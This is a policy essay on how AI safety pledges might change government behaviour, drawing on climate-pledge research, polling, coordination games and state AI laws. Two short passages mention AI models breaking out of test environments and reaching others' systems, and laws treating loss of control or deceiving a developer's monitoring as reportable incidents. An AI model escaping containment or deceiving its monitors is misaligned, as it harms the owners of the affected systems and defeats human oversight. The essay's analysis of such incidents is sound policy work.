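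These percentages reflect the expectations of people with a professional stake in the Paris Agreement, so they may well be too high. The pattern across countries is more believable, and it supports the critics, since shaming seems to work best on governments that might have acted anyway. Victor and his colleagues reply that willing governments also slip. When Russian gas supplies failed and energy prices rose, European governments had strong incentives to keep using coal, yet they kept emissions in line with their earlier goals. Victor and his colleagues think international visibility and domestic pressure plausibly helped. On this view, pledges do more to help willing governments keep their commitments in difficult periods than to persuade reluctant ones. An AI equivalent might be a British or Canadian government under pressure to cut its testing budget, or to waive tests for a company that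 threatens to launch elsewhere.

The respondents wanted scientists and neutral international organizations to do the shaming. Emily Carlton, one of the researchers, says neutral international organizations don't shame countries because their job is to get them to cooperate. She says campaign groups and the media are better at it. AI safety already has something like a neutral scientific body in the international expert report that governments have backed since Bletchley, but it has far fewer campaign groups and media outlets working on it than climate policy does.

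Foreign criticism could also backfire by making defiance seem patriotic. Matias Spektor, Umberto Mignozzetti and Guilherme Fasolin tested this with two survey experiments in Brazil, where Jair Bolsonaro's government had faced loud criticism over deforestation. They report in New Security Beat's *Does Foreign Climate Shaming Lead to Nationalist Backlash?* that strongly nationalist Brazilians were less inclined than others to want their country to express regret. Most preferred to reject the criticism and question the critics' motives, and only a small minority wanted to defy it by doing more of what was criticized.

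The researchers find this encouraging, and it may be for climate diplomacy, but it is less so for mobilization. A pledge fails as a tool for domestic supporters if most voters dismiss the criticism, whether or not any of them double down. Voters would also easily suspect foreign critics' motives on AI, because the critics' own companies may compete with the ones they want tested.

### Broad support, little organized effort

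American voters want the government to regulate AI. Balara (2026), in *Fox News Poll*, reports a May survey of 1,002 registered voters in which 77 percent called it extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation. Eighty percent said regulation should put protecting the public first, and 19 percent said promoting innovation. The margin was almost as wide among Republicans as among Democrats. The parties disagreed on whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI, which matters more for international pledges. Six in ten Democrats wanted it to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently, with voters overall split 51 to 49.

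The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* reports similar figures. In early 2026, 81 percent of likely voters in ten toss-up House districts preferred regulatory guardrails on AI, and 8 percent preferred no regulation. The institute campaigns for oversight of AI, and its question compared guardrails with no regulation, which makes almost any rule look good.

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, tested whether people would put safety ahead of innovation. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States to choose between pairs of made-up regulatory proposals. The proposals varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. These features varied independently, so the researchers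 could measure how much each one affected people's choices. Proposals that put safety first were chosen 12 percentage points more often than those that put innovation first, a gap about four times as large as for either of the other features. The preference for safety held in every country, though in China it was not statistically significant. The experiment concerned AI in workplaces, policing and war, so it provides little direct evidence about attitudes to frontier models and catastrophe. Two other findings matter for pledges. Respondents in five countries favored international rules, but Americans had no clear preference and Chinese respondents preferred national ones. Wealthier, better-educated people in managerial or professional jobs, whom politicians tend to hear from, also cared less about putting safety first than everyone else did.

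None of these surveys asked people to rank AI against everything else a government does. When Daniller and colleagues surveyed 3,554 American adults in July 2026, voters most wanted congressional candidates to talk about the economy, and many mentioned prices. In the same survey, 49 percent said they were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, nearly as many as were very concerned about the price of electricity (54 percent) or gas (56 percent). But someone who fears losing their job to AI may have no view on whether the government has published its evaluation reports.

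The November midterm elections gave the same impression. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states, found that about four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten the state of democracy. That leaves roughly three in ten voters for all other issues, from immigration to health care, and any who put AI first would be among them.

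In the model's terms, these polls measure what the median voter would like but provide very little evidence about σ. Breaking a safety pledge hurts a government only if some people change how they vote, donate or spend their free time because of it. A cause can survive low public attention, since a small group that cares intensely can outlast a large one that cares a little. But the AI industry is also a small group that cares intensely, and it has more money than the pledge's supporters.

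### Who would do the work

The AI safety field is tiny for one that hopes to influence governments. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that it had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers worldwide, including roughly 600 in technical research. The technical researchers mostly study models, and many of the others write policy papers. The number who could spend a month pressing a ministry for an overdue report must be small, especially outside Washington, London and Brussels.

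Campaign money has been just as lopsided. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025 with more than 100 million dollars to oppose what it considers heavy-handed AI regulation. In February 2026 Anthropic gave 20 million dollars to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. Both figures predate most of the midterm campaign, so they are not final totals. The safety side can also depend heavily on a company that safety rules would cover. A group funded this way might hesitate to publicize a shortfall if doing so meant drawing attention to its donor's embarrassing test result.

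In the model, opponents raise λ, the cost of acting. If the threat of industry spending raises λ from 1 to 1.25, the government's ideal effort falls from 1 to 0.8. With weak pressure (σ = 0.1) and fair monitoring, a pledge of 1.3 brings effort back up only to about 0.83, reversing a small part of the drop.

AI company employees are an unusual part of this constituency because they understand the technology, can see things that outsiders cannot, and would be hard for their employers to replace. In July 2026 more than 1,100 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the American government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. That is about as many people as McAleese had counted in the whole safety field a year earlier, though the two groups probably overlap. But signing a letter with a thousand colleagues is far easier than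 accusing one's own government of breaking its word, and employees have more leverage over companies than over governments. The Paris Declaration's pledge on whistleblower channels would probably help them most, but the United States has not signed the declaration.

### Borrowing other people's constituencies

If safety groups are too small to punish a government on their own, they could look for allies among people who already organize around AI for other reasons, most obviously opponents of data centers. AI data centers were a major factor for more than half of midterm voters, though not the most important issue, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Large majorities opposed having one built in their own community. Most opponents voted for Democrats, but most Republicans were opposed too.

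Residents fighting data centers are a real constituency, because they can see the problem from the road and have a local official to blame for it. It is less clear how a safety pledge would help them. They can often win at a planning meeting, where a national promise to test models for biological risks would be no use. A pledge to disclose where the largest training runs take place and how much power they use might help.

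Safety pledges are similarly mismatched with workers' interests. Unions have members, lawyers and long experience of holding governments to their promises, but an evaluation that shows a model to be safe does nothing to protect the jobs that model replaces. A pledge to notify the public before companies deploy much more capable systems would be more useful to them. Parents' groups might support a pledge on testing before release if the tests covered harm to children. That would extend the pledge well beyond severe risks, and a government could then meet it by protecting teenagers from chatbots while neglecting everything else. Broadening a pledge attracts more allies but also makes it easier for a government to satisfy by delivering only the popular parts.

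Cybersecurity is the best fit for mobilization. When models broke out of their test environments in the summer of 2026, they reached systems that belonged to others. Banks, hospitals and software companies want to hear about such incidents quickly, and safety researchers want the same information. These organizations also employ people who can tell when something is missing from a technical report. But many would be content to get the information privately, which makes them weaker allies. A bank that receives a confidential warning has little reason to complain in public that the government never published the report.

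### Where elections are not competitive

Shaming could work even on the many American legislators who hold safe seats and worry more about their own party's voters than about the general public. In Tingley and Tomz's experiments, criticism aimed only at shortfalls raised the approval gained from full compliance from 8 to 32 points among Democrats and from 7 to 22 among Republicans. A legislator who fears only a primary challenge would therefore still have a reason to keep the pledge, if some primary voters had heard about it.

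Mobilization would be harder in China, even though public support for regulating AI there was among the highest in the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed. Citizens cannot vote the government out, and a group that publicized a broken pledge would run risks that a British or Dutch group would not. Officials could still use a pledge against one another, for example when a ministry that wants stricter testing cites it in an argument over budgets. Outsiders would rarely see this happen, so evidence of it is hard to find.

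For such governments, the original reading of Melnick and Smith's model, in which the shaming cost comes from other countries, fits better than the domestic one. In the version where parties care only about policy, the pledge works even though climate policy does not affect elections. China's leaders would then keep a safety pledge because they cared what other governments thought of them or wanted something from those governments in return.

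## Focal points: pledges as a shared reference for coordination

A pledge could also change behavior without anyone at home pressing the government to keep it. If two governments want to do the same thing but haven't agreed on what, a number that one of them publicly pledges may settle it, and afterwards neither has a reason to deviate. This would suit AI safety, which has few organized supporters. But it works only where states would rather match each other than act differently.

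### When a prominent number is enough

Suppose states A and B are each setting a deadline for AI companies to report serious incidents, and either 72 hours or 15 days would work. Both states gain from choosing the same deadline, because companies that operate in both countries want a single one and officials could pool the reports more easily. In each cell of the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B chooses 72 hours | B chooses 15 days |
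| --- | --- | --- |
| A chooses 72 hours | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| A chooses 15 days | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

Let p be A's estimate of the probability that B will choose 72 hours. A's expected payoff is 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p, if it chooses 72 hours, and p + 3(1 − p), or 3 − 2p, if it chooses 15 days. So 72 hours is better for A when p is above one half. A pledge by B is therefore enough if it persuades A that B will more likely than not choose 72 hours, even if the pledge isn't binding and A doesn't trust it completely.

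Suppose the two states are deciding whether to make their companies wait three months for safety tests before releasing a new model. Waiting makes both states safer, but if only one waits, the other's companies win the market.

| | B waits | B releases at once |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A waits | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases at once | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If p is now the probability that B waits, A's expected payoff is 3p from waiting and 4p + (1 − p), or 1 + 3p, from releasing. Releasing is better by 1 whatever p is. A prominent date can change what A expects B to do, but here that makes no difference to A's choice. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and to get A to wait, a pledge would have to change the payoffs, for example through pressure from voters.

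In many real cases, the parties' interests only partly coincide. Both states may want a common deadline while each prefers the one already in its own law. Schelling thought that the less favored party would often accept the obvious choice, but later experiments are less encouraging. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) found that players often coordinate on a prominent label when their payoffs are equal, but much less often when the payoffs differ even slightly. *Focal Points and Payoff Information* reports that in some of these games, a 2 percent difference in payoffs led to less coordination than random choice would have produced. It still rejects the conclusion that labels matter only when interests coincide perfectly. *Overcoming coordination failure in games with focal points* (Rojo Arjona, Sitzia and Zheng, 2022) found that making the label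 more prominent helped in games with a constant degree of conflict, but not in games where the possible outcomes differed in inequality and efficiency.

In *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, higher monetary stakes improved coordination only when payoffs were symmetric. The seriousness of AI risk alone would therefore not be enough to bring together two governments that each prefer their own rule. But governments can talk to each other for months, which gives them a big advantage over players who must guess what the other will choose.

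### Numbers and dates

A pledge system can give governments focal points for what to pledge, such as a threshold, a test or a reporting deadline, and for when to pledge, such as a summit or a due date for new pledges. The Paris Agreement coordinates when parties pledge but does little to coordinate what they pledge, since each party chooses its own target.

A shared date helps a government that is willing to act but doesn't want to act alone. AI announcements seem to cluster around summits. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI, notes that President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI came out around the time of the Bletchley summit. China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, according to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies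 on AI Promises*. These examples are evidence only about timing, since officials may have saved finished plans for the summit. And if governments agree on a date but each brings a different kind of pledge, they have coordinated only when they act.

### Pledges in the laboratory

The two payoff tables assume that everyone knows which game they are playing. In a problem with a danger threshold, the game can depend on whether the players know where the threshold is. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips that cost 10 cents each and up to ten that cost 1 euro each. Every chip contributed paid each group member 5 cents, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, every member lost 15 euros. Before contributing, each student proposed a group total and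 pledged an individual amount, neither of which was binding.

When the threshold was known to be 150, the obvious solution was 15 chips each. If the other nine students gave 15, giving 15 cost the tenth 6 euros and saved them 15 euros, so it was in their interest to keep the pledge. Groups avoided the catastrophe in 18 of 20 games, including ten in which the size of the loss was uncertain. About half the students gave exactly 15 chips, and 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. In each of the two failures, a single student gave far less than promised.

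In another 20 games, the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and each chip beyond the hundredth lowered the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. An expensive chip cost the student who gave it 1 euro and was worth about 20 cents to them, including the usual 5 cents, and 2 euros to the group, so the game became a prisoner's dilemma. The average pledge rose slightly, from 14.5 chips to about 15.7, but the average group contribution fell from more than 150 chips to fewer than 80. Catastrophe was certain in 16 games and at least 80 percent likely in the other four.

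Uncertainty about the size of the loss did not hurt coordination. Governments that disagree about how bad an AI catastrophe would be might therefore still coordinate if they knew where the danger began, but they don't know this.

The later study, *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016), added review to a game of the harder kind. It put 195 students into groups of five and gave each student 5 cheap and 15 expensive chips. If a group contributed 50 chips or fewer, every member lost 20 euros. Above 50, the chance of this loss fell steadily to zero at 100. Each student first proposed a group target, and the median proposal became the target. Students then made individual pledges and contributed in two stages. In three of the four versions, they also graded one another, either after the pledges, between the two contribution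 stages or at the end.

Review raised targets and pledges but had little effect on contributions. Contributions rose most in the version with grades at the end, by 19 percent, but the increase was not statistically significant (P = .112). The average chance of catastrophe in that version fell from 84 to 62 percent.

The statistical analysis did find something like a focal point. Review led students to propose higher targets, higher targets went with higher pledges, and students who saw high pledges expected more from the others and gave more themselves. But one or two students who gave very little in the first stage were usually enough to ruin the outcome, because the others saw this and cut their second contributions. As an awkward side effect of the grading, students who pledged a lot got better grades before anyone had contributed, and worse ones at the end, when the others could see what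 they had given.

*Pledge-and-review in the laboratory* (Lippert and Tremewan, 2021) got better results from a different kind of review. Its 310 participants played in pairs, with a new partner in each of 20 rounds. Each had 12 units and could contribute some of them, and every unit contributed paid 0.75 to each partner. Under pledge-and-review, both partners saw the two pledges and voted on them. If both accepted, the pledges became contributions. Otherwise, both received a fallback payoff.

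With a fallback of 12 units each, average contributions were 5.5 units, compared with 2.6 in the ordinary game, and they didn't decline over the 20 rounds. Payoffs were about 10 percent higher. Payoffs rose by a similar amount both when the fallbacks were unequal and when players learned their fallbacks only after pledging. The theory behind the experiment had predicted a large gain only in the last case. Lippert and Tremewan suggest that the vote lets cooperative people test a partner without risk, because they can pledge a lot and refuse the deal if the partner pledges little.

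Schmidt and Ockenfels (2021), in *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation*, compared three rules for negotiating commitments in groups of four whose members differed in wealth and in what they gained from cooperating. Under the first, as in the Paris Agreement, each member chose an individual commitment. Under the second, all four had to agree on a list of contributions tailored to each member. Under the third, each member proposed a single minimum for everyone, and the lowest proposal applied to all who took part. Contributions reached 83 percent of the ideal level with the single minimum, compared with 45 percent with individual commitments and 48 percent with tailored lists. Fewer than half of the negotiations over tailored lists ended in agreement.

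### Why the results differ

The table compares the studies on two points that matter for national pledges.

| Game | Does one player's promise depend on the others' promises? | Is it binding? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), known threshold | No | No | 18 of 20 groups avoided catastrophe |
| Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), unknown threshold | No | No | Catastrophe at least 80% likely in every group |
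| Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) | No | No | Contributions up by 19% at most |
| Lippert and Tremewan | Yes, both must accept | Yes, once accepted | Payoffs up by about 10% |
| Schmidt and Ockenfels, individual commitments | No | Yes in one version, no in the other | 45% of ideal if binding, 34% if not |
| Schmidt and Ockenfels, single minimum | Yes, the lowest proposal applies to all | Yes in one version, no in the other | 83% of ideal if binding, 52% if not |

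Simple, nonbinding pledges worked very well when a known threshold made keeping them worthwhile. In the harder games, they did better when each promise depended on the others. The 2016 experiment had neither a known threshold nor conditional promises, and its review consisted of grades. In Lippert and Tremewan's game, review was a veto. No government can veto another's NDC, so their result is better evidence for conditional pledges, which take effect only if others act too, than for the Paris system.

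The nonbinding version of Schmidt and Ockenfels's experiment is the most relevant to AI, because nobody can force a government to keep an AI safety pledge. In that version, a single minimum still produced about 50 percent more than individual commitments. In another version, commitments were binding and all four members were identical, which made equal shares an obvious solution. Tailored lists then did as well as the single minimum, at 58 and 57 percent, but individual commitments still reached only 41 percent. So the lack of a focal point explains most of the trouble with tailored lists, but self-set pledges have another weakness. A player who raises an individual commitment contributes more and gets nothing extra from the others, whereas raising the lowest proposal for a common minimum commits everyone to more.

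These were students playing for small sums, and they could see exactly what everyone had contributed. *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations* (Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt, 2022) used a more realistic setting. At six one-day conferences, 120 student delegates represented ten governments, including the European Union. Half negotiated individual emissions pledges and half a uniform carbon price, both binding on those who voted for them. Emissions fell by about 20 percent on average under the carbon price and about 5 percent under individual pledges, though the difference was statistically significant only for 2050. More delegations also joined the carbon price agreement (93 percent against 80). But countries outside that agreement faced a border tax, and an AI pledge would have no such tax behind it. The tax gave exporters such as Russia and Saudi Arabia a reason to stay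 in and bargain for a lower carbon price.

### Candidates for AI

A carbon price works as a focal point because it is one number that means much the same thing everywhere. Barrett and Dannenberg observe that even in climate policy, governments wrote their Paris pledges in different terms, such as total emissions or emissions relative to a forecast, which made the pledges hard to compare. AI safety has no common unit, so if one government pledged 50 inspectors and another pledged a new testing laboratory, nobody could say which had promised more safety. A focal point for AI pledges would have to cover something much narrower than safety as a whole.

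Existing laws contain some candidate focal points. The table combines comparisons from CSIS, Gluck's (2026) *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*, and KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws*. The European row includes the voluntary code of practice that developers can sign to show how they will meet the AI Act.

| Law | Training compute above which the strictest duties can apply | Usual deadline for reporting an incident | Most urgent deadline | Testing by outsiders |
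| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | 15 days | 24 hours | Optional, but developers must disclose it |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | 72 hours | 24 hours | Optional, but developers must disclose it |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 operations | 15 days | 24 hours | Required |
| EU, AI Act and code | 10^25 operations | 5 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 2 days | Required by the code, with exceptions |

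**Training compute**, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, has come closest to being a focal point. The figure of 10^26 comes from Biden's executive order. Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but three states have since written its number into law. IAPP's *The new frontier* describes how New York amended its act to bring it closer to California's. It's less clear that lawmakers chose the number because they expected others to choose it. CSIS attributes the similarities to the same experts, companies and campaign groups working on all of these texts at about the same time. The EU also used the American figure as a benchmark, but settled on a tenth of it.

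Compute is easy to write into a rule. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) argues that rules covering only some models need clear criteria, because a test with several qualitative parts would create too much uncertainty, though it also urges care in choosing the metric. But developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so outsiders have to estimate it. CSIS cites estimates that only three models had passed 10^26 FLOP by May 2026, but the real number is probably higher because so many figures are unpublished.

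A developer can also stay below the compute threshold through distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one. New York's lawmakers tried to cover distilled models but dropped the idea. South Korea's AI law also uses compute thresholds, which ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) criticizes as blunt.

These thresholds become outdated quickly. Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (April 2026) that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it. Updating also creates a problem, because a threshold helps governments coordinate only while they expect one another to keep using it. If California, New York and Brussels each revise their thresholds on their own schedules, the thresholds could easily end up further apart.

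**Capability thresholds** describe what a model can do, such as give expert-level help in making a biological weapon. They should last longer than compute thresholds because the danger from a given capability stays much the same as training methods change. But only someone with access to the model and a good test can tell whether it has crossed the threshold, and a developer that doesn't want to know can choose a test that is likely to miss the capability. California and New York leave each company to define its own capability thresholds, so there is no common threshold to converge on.

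Agreeing on a capability line would not remove the difficulty in the 2012 experiment either. Students there could propose any total, but the real threshold was still somewhere else. A government that lets a company go slightly past the agreed line gains a commercial advantage and adds an unknown, perhaps small, amount of risk. So a capability line could help governments agree on what to measure, but it probably couldn't stop a government that wanted to go further.

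**Testing before release.** Releases are public, so each one gives outsiders an occasion to ask for the test results. This makes release a focal moment, and unlike summits, releases keep pace with the technology. California and New York already require developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments by the time they release a frontier model. But neither state requires any particular test, so a developer can comply with an undemanding one. A developer can also use a model internally for months before releasing it. Both laws require some disclosure about risks from internal use, and California's calls for a summary every three months.

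The phrase "before release" will stay useful, but the tests will need frequent replacement. Governments also have less reason to match one another here, because a long delay gives them the payoffs in the second table. A short test in a common format is much less burdensome and may give them the payoffs in the first.

The number of hours allowed for reporting an incident is the most promising candidate for a focal point. Hours are measured the same way in every country, and 24 hours will still be a sensible deadline for an emergency when today's models are obsolete. The three American laws already set a 24-hour deadline when there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. A state also gives up very little by matching another's deadline, assuming that the leading AI states want to match each other.

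Its weakness is that outsiders can't see an incident that a company never reports. Companies can also argue about when the reporting period starts. In California it starts when the developer discovers the incident, and in New York a "reasonable belief" that one has occurred is enough. The definition of an incident leaves even more room for argument. Under both laws, according to Gluck, loss of control counts if it causes death, injury or loss of property, and deceiving the developer's monitoring counts if it shows a materially increased risk. A model that broke out of a test environment without doing either might not count. A pledge to report "within 24 hours" would therefore also need a common definition of an incident, which governments would find harder to agree on than the number of hours.

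### Did Seoul bring Chinese companies along?

Company promises are the best example of convergence between rivals. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign the Seoul commitments in May 2024. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed a domestic set of AI Safety Commitments. Singer shows that the two texts have a lot in common. In both, companies promise to have testers attack their models to look for severe threats, to be open about what the models can and cannot do, and to set up internal structures for safety.

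Singer thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese ones, which came seven months later and use some identical wording. The Seoul organizers had approached Chinese companies before the summit, so those companies knew about the plan. Beijing also tends to launch a domestic version of an international idea before joining the international one, as it did before Bletchley.

But the companies may have been responding mainly to their own government. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, announced the commitments, and an industry alliance guided by the same ministry led the work. That alliance had already produced a self-discipline pledge in 2019 and 2020, well before Seoul, and its recommendations later contributed to binding Chinese rules on algorithms and deepfakes. A Chinese company might well have signed to please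 the ministry or to influence the next regulation, regardless of what OpenAI had promised.

The Seoul text centers on thresholds for intolerable risk, while the Chinese one concentrates on data security, infrastructure and open-source models. Singer suggests that Beijing may have considered red lines too restrictive while it was trying to boost the economy. The companies matched the Seoul text on promises that were fairly easy to keep and left out the one most likely to stop a product.

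The Seoul commitments probably gave the Chinese companies a template, and perhaps a reason to act in 2024 instead of later. The claim that they changed how those companies develop models is much harder to support. Compliance has been patchy even among Western signatories. A tracker cited by CSIS gave Anthropic a B− for keeping the Seoul commitments and other leading companies a C or worse. Showing that the commitments worked as a focal point would require an example of a company that adopted a particular test or threshold because it expected its rivals to do the same. Similar wording in the Seoul and Chinese commitments can't establish that, especially since both describe things many developers were already doing.

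## Learning: review of pledges when companies hold the expertise

New York gives AI developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California gives them 15 days. A third state would be learning if it chose 72 hours because an early report had helped New York stop an attack that California heard about too late. If it chose 72 hours because it expected other states to do the same, New York's deadline would be a focal point.

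For learning to work, governments have to try different measures and report the results in a form that others can compare. Reviewers then have to identify which measures worked best, and other governments have to adopt them. This process doesn't depend on voter anger, but it does require information about what happened, and in AI, companies usually have that information.

### Governing by experiment

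Sabel and Victor (2016) argue in *Making the Paris Process More Effective* that learning works better than bargaining when governments don't know what is feasible. The United States and the Soviet Union could negotiate limits on strategic weapons because each had a fair idea of what it wanted. A government that can't tell what a promise will require of it tends to prefer deadlock. Experimentalist governance instead splits a big problem into parts that someone already understands, such as deforestation for palm oil, and lets people with practical experience of each part look for solutions. In return, they must report their results to their peers, who compare them before the next round of revisions.

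De Burca, Keohane and Sabel (2014), in *Global Experimentalist Governance*, expect this kind of review to work only when governments cannot write and enforce a complete set of rules on their own, which is plainly true of frontier AI. Governments must also agree on the basic aim, as they more or less did at Bletchley. Companies, campaign groups or other outsiders must take part, because they know things that officials don't. Finally, nobody who prefers the status quo can have a veto, unless obstructing would leave them worse off.

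Sabel and Victor call this threat a penalty default, a harsh outcome such as exclusion from a valuable market for anyone who persistently refuses to share information or use it in good faith. The European Union could credibly threaten AI developers with one because the AI Act lets it restrict the sale of models that break the rules. The United States and China face no such threat if they refuse to let others review their pledges. Sabel and Victor hoped that China would accept scrutiny of its climate policies in return for tangible benefits, as it did when it joined the World Trade Organization.

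De Burca and colleagues also doubt that the method can work well where a bad choice would be very harmful and impossible to reverse. This probably limits its use in AI more than anything else. Governments can safely try different incident-reporting forms and keep the best one, but they can't safely test limits on dangerous capabilities this way, because they might learn that a country's limit was too weak only after a catastrophe.

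The model case is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments first agreed to halve their use of the most common ones, without knowing whether they could find every substitute in time. Committees for each sector, such as solvents or refrigerants, organized working groups that visited plants and ran pilot projects. In Boston Review's *Can the world meet the challenge of climate change?*, Sabel and Victor describe how the committee handling asthma inhalers consulted doctors, drug companies and device makers country by country and set schedules that kept patients safe. Once firms had invented inhalers with harmless propellants, the committee warned the industry that a ban on the old ones was coming.

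This case includes every step, from experiment to review to a change in the rules. Penalties and money also helped. Countries that undermined the treaty faced threats of trade sanctions, firms that lagged behind risked losing their markets, and a fund financed by rich countries paid nearly all of poorer countries' costs.

AI lacks some of these advantages. The ozone treaty limited formal committee membership to users, regulators and standard setters to reduce the risk that industry would capture the committees. The users could judge the results because they could see whether a refrigerator with a new coolant kept food cold. A hospital can tell whether an AI model reads scans well, but not whether the same model would help someone make a pathogen, and most of the people who could find out work for developers. The ozone treaty also had the support of DuPont, a leading producer that broke with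 other producers and demanded a phase-out, partly because the substitutes might be more profitable. An AI developer whose new model fails a safety test can only sell its older models instead.

Green (2021) objects that this approach will achieve little until governments address the conflicts between the winners and losers of climate policy. Battistoni, in *We Need Political Not Technological Innovation*, asks why the lessons of Montreal haven't done more for the climate in three decades. Sabel and Victor answer that climate negotiators copied the ozone treaty without its sector committees. That may be right, but it doesn't address Green's objection, which also applies to AI. A company can lose a launch because of a test result, and better information about the danger won't make it more willing to accept that loss.

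### How uncertainty makes governments cautious

Governments often have to pledge before they know what they can deliver. *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges* (Tørstad and Wiborg, 2023) models how this uncertainty affects the pledge. A government pledges p and will later deliver q, which is uncertain and has an expected value of μ. Any gap between the two carries a penalty, which is Ω times as large for missing the pledge as for beating it by the same amount. Ω is above 1 for a government that worries about compliance, perhaps because voters would punish a failure, and below 1 for one that cares more about looking ambitious.

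To get exact numbers, suppose that the cost rises with the square of the gap and that q is equally likely to land anywhere within s of μ. If the government leaves a safety margin d, so that p = μ − d, its expected cost is proportional to

(s + d)³ + Ω(s − d)³.

Setting the derivative to zero gives (s + d)² = Ω(s − d)², so the best margin is

d = s(√Ω − 1)/(√Ω + 1).

The margin grows with the uncertainty, s, and with the fear of falling short, Ω. The chance of meeting the pledge is √Ω/(√Ω + 1). In the table, a government expects to complete 30 evaluations of AI models in a year.

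| Government | Range of possible results | Ω | Pledge | Chance of meeting it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Minds both kinds of error equally | 15 to 45 | 1 | 30 | 50% |
| Fears falling short, poor information | 15 to 45 | 4 | 25 | 67% |
| Fears falling short, good information | 24 to 36 | 4 | 28 | 67% |
| Wants to look ambitious, poor information | 15 to 45 | 1/4 | 35 | 33% |
| Wants to look ambitious, good information | 24 to 36 | 1/4 | 32 | 33% |

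Governments are more likely to comply with cautious pledges, which could also explain the high compliance that Downs and colleagues distrusted. A government may promise little because it doesn't know what it can do, even if it would be willing to do more. Such a government needs information more than it needs the threat of punishment.

If review supplies that information, the cautious government raises its pledge from 25 to 28. It is no more likely to miss the higher pledge than the old one, because its forecast has improved too. The government that wants to look ambitious lowers its pledge from 35 to 32. So review should bring pledges closer to what governments will do, and some pledges will fall as a result.

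But the expected number of evaluations is 30 in every row. Tørstad and Wiborg take what the government delivers as given and model only its pledge, so better information doesn't change behavior in this model, even when it leads to a more ambitious pledge. Review would change behavior only if it also revealed a cheaper or better way of doing evaluations, which would raise μ, or if domestic supporters used the higher pledge to demand more.

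Tørstad and Wiborg tested the model on the first round of Paris pledges. They scored the vagueness of each pledge on 20 features, such as which gases it covered, and compared vagueness with ambition across 148 countries. Vaguer pledges were less ambitious on average, but the relationship was weak and clearly significant for only one of three measures of vagueness. It was stronger in more democratic countries on all three measures, which fits the idea that fear of a domestic backlash makes governments careful. In the most autocratic countries, vaguer pledges tended to be slightly more ambitious.

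In a survey, 766 people in five democracies chose between hypothetical climate agreements. They were about 25 percentage points more likely to choose an agreement when the chance that countries would meet its target rose from 20 to 50 percent. Doubling the target from a 20 to a 40 percent cut in emissions added only 6 points. Politicians who make modest promises and keep them may therefore be judging public preferences correctly.

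Tørstad and Wiborg inferred that cautious pledges lead to higher compliance but did not measure compliance. They also could not distinguish ignorance from deliberate vagueness. A government that could manage a 10 percent cut might promise "10 to 20 percent" depending on foreign aid, and review won't fix that. *The Ambition Trap* (2025), which Tørstad wrote with Hovi and colleagues, warns of the opposite danger, that pressure for ambitious pledges will lead to widespread failure to implement them.

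In AI, much of a government's uncertainty is about companies. A government that wants to promise to test every frontier model before release doesn't know how many there will be, how long the tests will take or whether developers will give it access. A democracy in this position would probably promise to test "some" models. Other governments can't help much by reviewing its pledge if they lack the same information.

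### What the Paris reviews have taught

The first reports under the Paris transparency system were due at the end of 2024. By the November 2025 climate summit, 109 countries producing about three quarters of global emissions had submitted one, according to Sustainability Magazine's *COP30*. More than 300 experts completed 50 reviews in 2024 and 2025, according to EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026).

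The best evidence on what countries learned comes from the UN climate secretariat's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (UNFCCC, 2026), which draws on ten submissions by countries and groups of countries and on reports from 91 developing countries. More than 20 countries said expert reviews and exchanges with their peers had helped them follow the rules, find gaps and improve their reporting. Many also said the process had improved coordination between ministries. One country plans to use its review to improve its emissions projections and its tracking of climate policies.

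Most of this learning is about how to write a better report. That can still be very useful, because a government that can't measure its emissions can't tell whether a policy has reduced them. But it falls well short of the evidence Sabel and Victor wanted about which policies work. They proposed that governments also report what they were trying, including risky policies that might fail. They suggested that a few willing countries go first, and that reviewers ask what each had learned rather than whether it had promised enough.

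The countries' accounts should also be discounted somewhat, because many of the countries were asking for more money in the same documents. That gave them reason to say both that the process was valuable and that they couldn't afford it. Many developing countries had not yet been through a review.

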